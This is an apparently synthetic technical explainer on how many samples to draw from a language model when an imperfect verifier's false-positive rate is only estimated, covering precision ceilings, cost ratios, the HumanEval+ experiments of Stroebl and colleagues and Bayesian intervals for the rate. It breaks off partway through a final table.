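# Choosing how many samples to draw when a verifier's false-positive rate is only estimated

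## Resampling with an imperfect verifier, and the ceiling on accuracy

Resampling, or repeated sampling, means giving a language model the same task several times and submitting one of its answers. It can improve results because the model's output is partly random, so a model that fails on one attempt may succeed on another. This helps only if a verifier can pick out a good attempt. In programming, the verifier is often a set of unit tests, which run the code on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. In mathematics or general question answering, it may be an LLM judge, which is a second language model prompted to assess the answer, or a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score.

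The generator is the model that writes the candidate answers, and the verifier is whatever accepts, rejects or scores them without access to the truth. A formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but most verifiers are less dependable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call unit tests and LLM judges imperfect verifiers because both let some wrong answers through. The sample count, n (also written N, K or T), is the maximum number of candidates the system draws for one task.

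The formulas below are for first-accepted selection, in which the system submits the first candidate that the verifier accepts and abstains (submits nothing) if the verifier rejects all n. In top-score selection, the system draws all n candidates and submits the one with the highest score. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) describes this method under its usual name, best-of-N. Top-score selection needs a separate formula because its accuracy depends on how the verifier behaves at the very top of its score range.

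### Two rates under one name

Two probabilities describe a verifier that accepts or rejects answers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it accepts an answer if the answer is correct, and the false-positive rate (FPR, or f) is the probability that it accepts an answer if the answer is wrong. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical treatment of how unreliable problem-solvers combine, calls the TPR completeness and the FPR the false-acceptance rate.

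Precision is a different quantity, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Some papers also use "false-positive rate" for one minus precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use the term that way. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models for mathematical reasoning, calls the same share the "false positive probability".

A verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) differs from the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose each sample has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, and the verifier has a true-positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. Out of 1,000 samples, 300 are correct and the verifier accepts 270 of them. The other 700 are wrong, and it accepts 70 of those. The FPR is 70 out of 700, or 10%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 70 out of 340, or 20.6%.

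Now give the same verifier a harder task, with a solve rate of 0.1. It accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Its FPR is still 10%, yet half of what it accepts is wrong. At a solve rate of 0.01 it accepts 9 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, and 92% of the accepted answers are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p))

Aksu states the rule in odds, which makes it easier to work out mentally. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are the odds before checking, p/(1 − p), multiplied by TPR/FPR. The verifier in the example multiplies the odds by 9, whatever the task. Odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7, a precision of 79.4%, and odds of 1 to 9 become even. *NOVA* (2026), on the limits of discovering knowledge with AI, applies the same reasoning to a search for new results. As valid new results become scarce, invalid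 ones come to dominate what the search accepts, even when the FPR is small.

Confusing the two quantities can make compatible findings look opposed. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates, measured as the share of passing answers that are wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used their released samples to measure the FPR, which is the share of wrong answers that pass. The FPR rose with the strength of the generator, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and Iyengar presented this as a replication. Both trends can hold at once. Suppose that 10% of the weak model's programs and 90% of the strong model's are correct, and that the tests pass every correct program. With FPRs of 1.5% and 31%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, against about 3% of the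 strong model's. The strong model's mistakes pass the tests more often, presumably because they are subtler, but it makes far fewer of them.

So neither the FPR nor the precision depends on the verifier alone. The FPR depends on what kind of wrong answers the generator produces, and Iyengar concludes that anyone who changes the generator must measure the verifier again. Precision also depends on the solve rate, so a precision measured on easy tasks is too high for hard ones.

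### The success formula for one task

The chance that first-accepted selection ends in a correct answer follows from two quantities per sample:

a = TPR·p, the probability that a sample is correct and the verifier accepts it

s = a + FPR·(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts a sample at all

For the system to succeed on exactly its k-th sample, the verifier must reject the k − 1 samples before it and then accept a correct one. That has probability (1 − s)^(k−1)·a. Adding these up from k = 1 to k = n gives a geometric series, whose sum is

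probability of success = (a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The right-hand factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the n samples, and a/s is the precision. As n grows, the right-hand factor approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches a/s, which Iyengar calls the precision ceiling. Drawing more samples makes the system more likely to submit an answer, but that answer is no more likely to be correct, because an accepted answer has the same chance of being correct whenever it was drawn.

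In the running example (p = 0.3, TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1), a is 0.27 and s is 0.34, so the ceiling is 0.27/0.34, or 79.4%. The table lists the possible outcomes alongside coverage, the probability that at least one of n samples is correct, 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| n | Coverage | Correct answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted | Nothing submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% |
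| 2 | 51.0% | 44.8% | 11.6% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 69.5% | 18.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.2% | 20.3% | 1.6% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 78.9% | 20.4% | 0.7% |
| no limit | 100% | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0% |

The shortfall from the ceiling, as a fraction of the ceiling, is (1 − s)^n. To come within 1% of the ceiling, n must be at least ln(0.01)/ln(1 − s), which is 11.1 here, so 12 samples suffice. When s is small, the required n is roughly 4.6/s, so a hard task with a strict verifier needs many more samples before accuracy levels off. With p = 0.01, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.01, the ceiling is 47.6% and coming within 1% of it takes 242 samples.

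The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio of TPR to FPR. Halving both rates, to a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05, leaves the ceiling in the example at 79.4% but raises the number of samples needed to get within 1% of it from 12 to 25. An FPR of exactly zero removes the ceiling, provided that the generator sometimes succeeds and the verifier sometimes accepts a correct answer. Rejecting correct answers then only adds time, which is why Stroebl and colleagues treat it as the lesser problem when a proof checker does the verifying. At any fixed FPR above zero, a lower TPR also lowers the ceiling.

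Some systems draw all n candidates and then pick at random among those the verifier accepted. This gives the same success probability as taking the earliest accepted candidate. Iyengar proves this by assigning each candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1, independent of whether the candidate is correct and whether the verifier accepts it. Each accepted candidate is then equally likely to be the earliest, so taking the earliest is equivalent to picking one at random. Because the candidates are independent draws from one generator, their actual order works as well as a shuffled one.

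The two procedures do differ in how many samples they draw. Aksu derives that a system that stops at its first acceptance draws (1 − (1 − s)^n)/s samples on average. This never exceeds 1/s. In the example, with a limit of 10 samples, that system draws 2.9 on average, while the system that draws them all draws 10.

The formula assumes that, given the task, each candidate's outcome is independent of the others'. Iyengar notes that duplicated or near-duplicated answers may violate this assumption and bias the predictions, especially at large n. A loop that shows the generator its earlier failures violates it.

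Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weak model therefore cannot match a strong one through resampling, with any number of samples, if the strong model's accuracy on a single sample exceeds the weak model's precision. In the example, a model that solves the task 80% of the time on one attempt beats unlimited resampling from the model that solves it 30% of the time.

Another is that the problem is hard to see in a short trial. Iyengar shows that the success rate with an imperfect verifier is lower than with a verifier that has the same TPR and no false positives, by at most n times the FPR. In the example, two samples give 44.8% with the real verifier and 46.7% with an FPR of zero, a difference that few trials could detect. At ten samples the figures are 78.2% and 95.7%.

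### Why averages over tasks mislead

The analysis so far covers one task with one solve rate. Benchmarks and real workloads contain many tasks, and putting their average solve rate into the formula gives badly wrong results.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements of coverage, using up to 10,000 samples per problem from open models. Coverage kept rising over four orders of magnitude in the number of samples, and its logarithm often roughly followed a power law in that number. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. These figures come from 2024 models and are no guide to what current ones can do. Later work still uses the data, and the distinction between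 having a correct answer among the samples and being able to find it still holds.

Coverage over a set of tasks is the average of the coverage on each. In programming, coverage with k samples is called pass@k. To estimate it without drawing new batches, Brown and colleagues drew N samples per problem, counted the C correct ones, and computed the chance that a random subset of k contains at least one of them. That chance is one minus the ratio of the number of ways to choose k samples from the N − C wrong ones to the number of ways to choose k from all N.

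Iyengar used these samples to show that calculating coverage from an average solve rate can overstate it. On 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average solve rate of 27%. If every problem were that hard, ten tries would give a coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61%. The gap arises because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so ten tries at those help little, and most of the ten tries at the easy problems are redundant.

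Spreading the solve rates out around a fixed average always lowers the average coverage, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^n rises steeply at small p and then flattens. For example, if half the tasks have a solve rate of 54% and the other half have a solve rate of zero, the average solve rate is still 27%, but the average coverage at ten samples is 50%.

The average solve rate also overstates precision. For that invented mixture and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, the average solve rate of 27% would put the ceiling at 76.9%. The true ceiling is 91.4% on the solvable half and zero on the other half, where every acceptance is a mistake, so it averages 45.7%. Anyone who plans with a p estimated by pooling all samples from all tasks will expect far too much from large n.

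Brown and colleagues report that coverage on MATH for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rises from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. To select correct answers from the samples, they tried majority voting (submitting the most common final answer), choosing the sample with the highest reward-model score, and a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples, and the largest improvement any of them made between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Using the same samples, Iyengar puts majority voting near 43% while coverage reaches 98%.

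The 43% comes from majority voting rather than first-accepted selection, so it is not a value of a/s. It falls short of the 98% coverage because a correct answer that turns up once in a thousand samples never becomes the most common one. The 98% may itself overstate the generator's ability, since coverage on MATH counts any sample with the right final answer, however it got there, and thousands of tries leave room for lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues checked for this by hand on GSM8K, an easier set of school mathematics problems. They read 105 chains of reasoning that had ended in a correct answer and judged over 90% of them sound. That is some reassurance, but the benchmark was easier than MATH, and only 15 of the chains came from problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time.

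In programming, Brown and colleagues treated the tests as ground truth, so their figures have no such gap between coverage and success. The tests were imperfect, however. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same program. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had listed correct solutions that failed the tests. These examples mostly show tests rejecting correct programs or giving inconsistent results. Brown and colleagues counted any wrong program that passed as a solution.

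### Wrong answers, abstention and the choice of n

The success probability never falls as n rises, but in the table the share of wrong answers rises along with the share of correct ones, while abstentions shrink. Wrong answers go from 7% of tasks at n = 1 to 20.3% at n = 10. This matters because a wrong answer can do more harm than no answer. Code with a hidden bug, for example, can cost more once in use than the labour it saved. If wrong answers did no more harm than abstentions, the ceiling would only be a reason to stop paying for samples at some point.

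The cost ratio, c, is the harm of submitting a wrong answer divided by the benefit of submitting a correct one, with abstaining worth zero. Stroebl and colleagues score outcomes this way, with ratios from 0 to 8, and note that security-sensitive uses could call for a ratio well above 1. They offer no evidence on which ratio fits any actual deployment, so the user has to supply the ratio.

With a correct answer worth 1, the expected payoff on one task is

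((a − c·FPR·(1 − p))/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n)

The sign of this expression does not depend on n. If precision is above c/(1 + c), every further sample raises the expected payoff, so if samples are free, the best n is as large as possible. If precision is below that threshold, every sample lowers the expected payoff and the best n is zero. For a cost ratio of 4, the threshold is 80%, just above the running example's precision of 79.4%, so the system should abstain from the start.

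The best number of samples lies between those extremes when tasks differ and the system cannot tell which kind it has. In the earlier mixture, half the tasks have a solve rate of 54% and half are hopeless. With the same verifier and a cost ratio of 1, the expected payoff per task is 0.17 at n = 1, peaks at 0.24 at n = 3, and falls to 0.09 by n = 10. From n = 17 on it is negative, which is worse than never answering. The payoff falls because each rejection is evidence that the task is hopeless. After three rejections, the chance that the task is solvable has dropped from 50% to 12%, and a fourth sample is more likely to bring a false acceptance than a correct answer. Stroebl and colleagues measured low, finite optima of this kind on real code.

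These calculations assume that p, TPR and FPR are known. In practice, they come from a pilot in which someone labels several samples from each of a small set of tasks for correctness and runs them through the verifier. Extrapolating from accuracy at small n cannot generally replace measuring the verifier. Dorner et al. (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that performance at high compute generally cannot be predicted from observations at low compute, whether one picks the top-scoring sample or samples until the verifier accepts one.

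The FPR estimate can rest on so few labelled answers that changing one label reverses the decision. Suppose a pilot contains 20 wrong answers. If the verifier accepts one of them, the estimated FPR is 5%; if it accepts two, the estimate is 10%. With p = 0.3, a TPR of 0.9 and a cost ratio of 4, an FPR of 5% gives a precision of 88.5%, and it is best to draw as many samples as the budget allows. With an FPR of 10%, it is best to draw none. The problem is how to choose n when the FPR estimate is this uncertain.

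## Unit tests on HumanEval: the best number of attempts as measured

HumanEval's 164 problems come with human-written unit tests that leave many inputs unchecked. MBPP is a similar set of simple programming tasks. EvalPlus later added many more tests to both benchmarks to create HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the ground truth, so a program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones counted as a false positive. This let them identify which accepted programs were wrong, which a deployed system cannot do.

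Stroebl and colleagues used at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 per task on MBPP+. The models range from CodeGen and Vicuna-7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They published the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but all the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sample counts below may not hold for newer ones.

One HumanEval task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also converted every number to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed them, but it failed an extended test with decimal numbers. In another task, a program passed the original tests but ran too slowly on the larger inputs in the extended set.

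The extended tests are an imperfect measure of correctness. Stroebl and colleagues note that any bugs these tests miss would make the verifier worse than it appears. The tests may also reject some acceptable programs, because the task descriptions often don't specify how to handle unusual inputs. In one task, some programs raised an error when given an empty list, while the extended tests required them to return an empty list. A user might accept either behaviour, but the experiment counts the error as a wrong answer.

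The experiment also contains no false negatives (correct programs that the verifier rejects), because Stroebl and colleagues removed 14 tasks from HumanEval+ and 29 from MBPP+ on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones. The true-positive rate (TPR) on the remaining tasks is therefore 1. They report that putting the removed tasks back did not change the results significantly, but they did not measure how the best sample count would change with tests written by a language model. Many real projects have no human-written tests and would have to rely on such tests, which can reject correct programs as well as accept wrong ones.

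### What unlimited attempts could achieve

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues compared accuracy on a single sample with the precision ceiling, which is the accuracy that resampling would reach with unlimited attempts. They estimated the ceiling from the share of accepted programs that also pass the extended tests. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relation was nearly linear across several model families on both benchmarks.

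GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy exceeded the ceilings of several weaker models, so none of them could match one GPT-4o call by resampling with these tests. These accuracies are averages over the benchmark, so a weak model may still do better on particular tasks.

The ceilings of the weakest models are the least certain. If none of a model's programs passes the original tests on a task, its precision on that task can't be measured. Stroebl and colleagues computed bounds by setting the missing precision to 1 and to 0. They drew 1,000 programs per task for Command Light to reduce the problem, but a substantial fraction of the tasks still had no passing program.

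Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The relation between model strength and ceiling was steeper when measured on those tasks alone. Improving their tests should raise the ceiling far more than adding tests evenly across the benchmark.

### The best number of attempts when wrong answers cost something

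In the second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best number of attempts to allow. For each task, they put a model's 200 programs in random order, checked up to the first n against the original tests, and submitted the first program that passed. The reward was 1 for a correct program, 0 if none of the first n passed, and 0, −1, −2, −4 or −8 for a wrong program, depending on the cost ratio. They repeated this with 1,000 random orderings of the same programs and averaged the reward for every n up to 200.

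At a cost ratio of 4, the best n was 5 or less for all four models plotted, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough cost ratios, the best n was zero, because even the first attempt lost more on average than it gained. GPT-4o's curves were nearly flat, so extra attempts made little difference. These results exclude the price of computation. Including it would make the best n the same or lower.

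The shuffling approximates a quantity that one can also calculate exactly. Suppose that a task has N samples, of which the verifier accepts A, and that C of the accepted samples are correct. With cost ratio c, the expected reward on that task is

((C − c·(A − C))/A) · (1 − (ways to choose n samples from the N − A rejected ones)/(ways to choose n from all N))

The first factor is the average value of an accepted answer, and the second is the chance that the first n samples include one. On a hard task, 10 of 200 programs might pass the original tests, with only 4 of those correct. At a cost ratio of 1, an accepted answer is then worth −0.2 on average. The chance of accepting an answer rises from 23% at n = 5 to 95% at n = 50, so the expected loss grows from about 0.05 to 0.19. On an easy task with 160 correct programs and no false positives, the expected reward is already near its maximum by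 n = 3. The average reward over many tasks can therefore rise quickly over the first few attempts and then decline slowly.

The exact position of the peak is less reliable than the shape of the curve. Repeated shuffling averages out the effect of order, but the set of tasks stays the same. At a cost ratio of 4, one task switching from a correct to a wrong submission lowers the average over 150 tasks by 5/150, or 0.033. Near a flat peak, a difference of that size can move the best n by several attempts. The peak was also found in hindsight, with the extended tests available for every task, while someone choosing n for a new workload has labels for a pilot at most.

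The result also depends on the assumed cost ratio. A team that reviews every program before using it may catch most of the errors, which lowers the ratio and allows a higher n. The scoring also counts abstention as zero. If abstaining instead loses d, perhaps because a programmer must then write the code, a correct answer gains 1 + d relative to abstaining and a wrong one loses c − d. The ratio becomes (c − d)/(1 + d), which is about 2.3 when c = 4 and d = 0.5.

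Stroebl and colleagues also asked models to follow style instructions on naming, comments and length. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones broke these instructions more often than correct programs did. Wrong programs that reach a codebase may be harder to read and repair, as well as being incorrect.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose with the attempt number. Attempts are independent, so the cause is again the mixture of tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model. The easy ones usually have an answer accepted within a few attempts, so later attempts are mostly on the hard ones.

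An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Of 1,000 tasks, 500 have a solve rate of 80% and 500 have a solve rate of 5%. The tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones, on every task and at every attempt.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Easy tasks among them | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 425 | 58 | 12% |
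| 2 | 518 | 90 | 93 | 42 | 31% |
| 3 | 382 | 16 | 31 | 35 | 53% |
| 4 | 315 | 3 | 18 | 30 | 62% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) stays at 10%, but the share of wrong answers rises fivefold in four attempts. It levels off at 66%, which is the share on the hard tasks alone.

The last column gives the best n for each cost ratio c. An attempt is worth making if less than 1/(1 + c) of the answers it adds are wrong. This threshold is 50% for a ratio of 1, 20% for a ratio of 4 and 11.1% for a ratio of 8. In the example, the best n is 2 at a ratio of 1 and 1 at a ratio of 4. At a ratio of 8 it is zero, because 11.9% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are already wrong. The measured curves have the same pattern, which Stroebl and colleagues reproduced in a mathematical model with two levels of difficulty.

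The pattern was much weaker for the Code Llama and Command families. Their share of wrong answers rose far more gradually with the attempt number than the steep rise for Llama 3.1 70B, and their best n was much higher, especially at low cost ratios. The December 2024 version of *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already reported this exception without finding an intuitive reason for it, and the later version gives none either. The exception limits the use of general rules such as "never more than five attempts". The Code Llama models fit that rule at a cost ratio of 4, but at lower ratios a limit taken from Llama 3.1 70B would stop them too early.

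### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

Part of the difference between models may come from the kind of wrong program they write. On HumanEval, Iyengar measured an FPR that rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between single-sample accuracy and this FPR was 0.97, where 1 would mean identical orderings. On MBPP+ it was 0.95 across ten models, and the public tests of CodeContests gave the same ordering for three generators. Iyengar's replication, from October 2026, reuses the programs and labels of Stroebl and colleagues, so any errors in them would affect it too.

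This trend does not contradict the lower ceilings of weaker models, because the ceiling describes accepted programs and the FPR describes wrong ones. A stronger model's accepted answers are more reliable only if its odds of solving a task grow faster than the FPR on its mistakes.

The FPR is about 21 times as high for GPT-4o as for Vicuna-7B. With a TPR of 1, the stronger model's accepted answers are therefore more reliable only if its odds of being correct are more than about 21 times as high. Suppose the stronger model solves 90% of tasks, or odds of 9 to 1. The two models' accepted answers are then equally reliable if the weaker model's odds are about 0.44 to 1, a solve rate of 30%. If the weaker model solves more than that, its accepted answers are more reliable than the stronger model's, despite its lower solve rate. This arithmetic treats all tasks as equally hard, so it is only a rough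 guide to a benchmark average. Judging by the measured ceilings on HumanEval and MBPP, the gain in solve rate generally outweighed the rise in the FPR.

The rise probably occurs because weak models make many crude errors, such as programs that crash on any input, which even a few tests catch. Studies of language models as verifiers found a similar pattern. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers, found that stronger generators made fewer surface-level errors and that verifiers detected their wrong answers less often. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), on open-ended mathematics, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all identified errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, more easily than errors by the other two. With verifiers that give scores, the effect depends on the acceptance threshold.

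Disputed labels may account for some of GPT-4o's 31%. Stroebl and colleagues expect ambiguous task descriptions to affect weak and strong models alike, though they did not test this. Even if they are right, label errors would affect a strong model's FPR much more, because fewer of its programs are wrong. Suppose that 3% of every model's programs pass the original tests and fail the extended ones only because of an ambiguity. This adds about 3 percentage points to the FPR of a model that is wrong 90% of the time, but 30 points if the model is wrong only 10% of the time. Anyone who measures a strong model's FPR should therefore read the accepted programs marked wrong before relying on the number.

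The link between capability and the FPR may also explain the gradual rise in the Code Llama family. If the hard tasks that remain after many attempts have a solve rate of 2%, tests with an FPR of 1.5% rarely accept an answer, and 42% of the answers they accept are wrong. With an FPR of 31%, the tests accept about one attempt in three, and 94% of the accepted answers are wrong. A model whose mistakes are crude would therefore accumulate wrong answers slowly, and its best n would be higher. Solve rates spread more evenly between 0 and 1 could have a similar effect, because no large group of easy tasks would drop out at once. Neither Stroebl and colleagues nor Iyengar tested these explanations, but the released samples contain the solve rates and FPRs needed to do so.

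## A worked choice of n when the false-positive rate is an estimate

With known rates and free samples, the best n on a single task is, as before, either zero or unlimited, because every attempt that the system reaches has the same expected value:

TPR·p − c·FPR·(1 − p)

Here c is the cost ratio.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) shows that the best n is still either zero or unlimited when each attempt has a price. Raising the limit from n to n + 1 changes the expected payoff by the net value of one attempt (its value minus its price) times the probability that the verifier rejects the first n. That probability shrinks as n grows, but it never changes whether the extra attempt raises or lowers the expected payoff. The only effect a price can have on the best n is therefore to change it from unlimited to zero.

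Emadi's example has a solve rate of 0.2, a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.05 and a cost ratio of 5. Each attempt gains 0.18 and loses 0.20 on average. With one attempt, the system submits a correct answer on 18% of tasks and a wrong one on 4%. With no limit on attempts, it submits a correct answer on 82% and a wrong one on 18%. The score would rise sharply on a benchmark that treats wrong answers and abstentions alike, even though the expected payoff falls from −0.02 to −0.09.

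The best n is finite if the system pays for all n samples at once, for example because it draws them in parallel to save time. In the earlier example, with a solve rate of 0.3, a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.1 and a cost ratio of 1, an attempt is worth 0.20 and the verifier rejects 66% of samples. The n-th sample matters only if the verifier rejects the n − 1 before it, so it adds 0.20 × 0.66^(n−1). At a price of 0.01 per sample, the best batch is 8 samples. If the system pays for one attempt at a time and stops at the first acceptance, the same price sets no limit on n, and the system draws 2.9 samples on average.

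The price of an attempt may also differ between tasks. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), on dividing attempts among tasks, reports that correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload, and that tasks with lower pass rates had longer outputs. Attempts on hard tasks therefore cost more when they are billed by the token.

Even with no penalty for drawing more samples, the best n can be finite if the task's difficulty is unknown, as in the earlier mixture of solvable and hopeless tasks.

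### A model with easy and hard tasks

In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues describe a model that divides tasks into easy ones, which the generator solves at least half the time, and hard ones, which it solves less often. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of the tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program (a TPR of 1) and a quarter of the wrong ones (an FPR of 0.25).

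The value of attempt k is a sum over the two kinds of task:

share × (rejection probability)^(k−1) × (probability of a correct acceptance − c × probability of a wrong acceptance)

On an easy task, one attempt leads to a correct acceptance with probability 0.87, a wrong acceptance with probability 0.13 × 0.25 = 0.0325, and a rejection with probability 0.0975. On a hard task, the three probabilities are 0.13, 0.2175 and 0.6525. At a cost ratio of 1, an attempt is worth +0.8375 on an easy task and −0.0875 on a hard one. The first three attempts are therefore worth

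0.58 × 0.8375 − 0.42 × 0.0875 = +0.449

0.58 × 0.0975 × 0.8375 − 0.42 × 0.6525 × 0.0875 = +0.023

0.58 × 0.0975² × 0.8375 − 0.42 × 0.6525² × 0.0875 = −0.011

The third attempt lowers the reward, and so does every later one, so the best n is 2.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Easy tasks among them | Value of the attempt | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | +0.449 | 0.449 |
| 2 | 33.1% | 17.1% | +0.023 | 0.472 |
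| 3 | 18.4% | 3.0% | −0.011 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 11.7% | 0.5% | −0.010 | 0.452 |
| no limit | | | | 0.432 |

A quicker way to find the same n is to compare each attempt's gain on easy tasks with its loss on hard tasks. An attempt is worth making while the ratio of gain to loss is above 1. On the first attempt, the gain is 0.486 and the loss is 0.037, a ratio of 13.2. The verifier rejects an attempt on a hard task 6.7 times as often as one on an easy task, so each further attempt divides the ratio by 6.7. The ratio is 2.0 at the second attempt and 0.3 at the third, so n is 2.

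Stroebl and colleagues ran the model with losses of 0.7, 1 and 2 for a wrong answer, and their parameter values give a best n of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. The best n stays at 1 up to a cost ratio of about 5.1. Above that ratio, even the first attempt loses more than it gains.

Their printed formula for the value of an attempt appears to contain a slip. It correctly updates the shares of easy and hard tasks after each rejection. But it then computes the chance of reaching the attempt from those updated shares instead of the original ones, so it counts the earlier rejections twice. As printed, the formula gives a value of 0.039 instead of 0.023 for the second attempt, and −0.025 instead of −0.011 for the third. The slip affects only a positive multiplier, so the signs and the best n stay the same.

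Two groups are a crude summary of 150 tasks. The hard group's average of 0.13 covers tasks that the model never solves and some that it solves almost half the time. The two-group model explains why the reward rises and then falls, but its exact optimum matters less. Planning with many levels of difficulty requires a fuller estimate from a pilot.

### The FPR at which n becomes finite

After many rejections, almost every open task is hard, so the sign of a late attempt's value depends on the hard tasks alone. The best n is finite only if an attempt on a hard task loses more than it gains:

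FPR > TPR·p / (c·(1 − p)), with p the solve rate on hard tasks

For Llama 3.1 8B at a cost ratio of 1, this switch point is 0.13/0.87, or 0.149. If the FPR is lower, further attempts are worthwhile even on hard tasks, and n should be as large as possible. The switch point falls as the cost ratio rises, to 0.075 at a ratio of 2 and 0.037 at a ratio of 4. At a ratio of 4, a verifier must reject more than 96% of wrong programs to justify unlimited sampling.

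The solve rate and FPR of the easy tasks do not enter the formula, so they affect how large a finite n should be but not whether n is finite. Measurements on easy tasks are therefore a poor guide to whether a system should keep drawing samples.

If the generator can never solve some of the tasks, the switch point is zero. An attempt on such a task can produce only a rejection or a wrong submission, so its value is −c·FPR. These tasks also stay open longest, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. They therefore eventually make up most of the open tasks, even if there are few of them at the start. The best n is therefore finite at any positive cost ratio and any positive FPR.

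Suppose the FPR is 0.10, below the switch point of 0.149. If 5% of all tasks move from the hard group to an unsolvable one, the best n drops from unlimited to 9. The reward at n = 9 is 0.598, compared with 0.586 with no limit. If one task in a thousand is unsolvable, the best n is 38. A small unsolvable share therefore makes the best n finite but not small, and ignoring that share loses little reward.

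A pilot rarely shows whether a task is unsolvable. If a generator fails a task 20 times in a row, its solve rate may be zero, or it may be 2%, which would produce the same result two times out of three. Which rate is correct matters little for the first few attempts, but it can determine whether a limit of 10 is better than a limit of 100.

### Estimating the FPR from 50 wrong answers

Stroebl and colleagues treat the FPR as known. The new calculation below extends their model. It keeps their solve rates, shares and TPR, but estimates the FPR from an invented pilot in which the verifier accepted 12 of 50 wrong answers.

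The usual estimate of the false-positive rate is the observed share of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, here 12/50 or 0.24. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models with imperfect judges, uses this estimate. In the two-difficulty model, 44% of single samples are wrong, so someone would have to label about 113 randomly chosen answers to find 50 wrong ones. The other 63 would help estimate the solve rates and the TPR.

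The exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the FPRs that the data do not rule out, from 0.131 to 0.382. If the FPR were 0.131, 12 or more acceptances out of 50 would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.382, 12 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the switch point of 0.149, so we cannot tell from these 50 labels, at 95% confidence, whether n should be finite.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares several such intervals on simulated data and advises against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution when a dataset has fewer than a few hundred items. In its simulations with 100 items, the 95% version contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The normal interval also shrinks to a single point at 0 if the verifier accepts none of the wrong answers, whereas the exact interval for 0 acceptances out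 of 50 runs from 0 to 0.071. At a cost ratio of 4, the switch point of 0.037 lies inside the exact interval, so even rejecting all 50 wrong answers would not justify unlimited sampling.

The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is a corrected form of the normal interval. For 12 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 0.143 to 0.374. Both the Wilson and Bayesian intervals still contain 0.149.

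The Bayesian method also gives a probability distribution over the FPR, which can be used directly to choose n. If every FPR from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the pilot, then after the verifier accepts S of N wrong answers, the distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). For this pilot it is Beta(13, 39), which has a mean of 13/52 = 0.25 and a 95% interval of 0.143 to 0.375.

The table groups the possible FPRs by the n that would be best if the FPR were known, at a cost ratio of 1. The last column shows the probability, given the pilot, that the true FPR lies in each range.

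| True FPR | Best n | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.149 | no limit | 3.4% |
| 0.149 to 0.154 | 4 or more | 0.8% |
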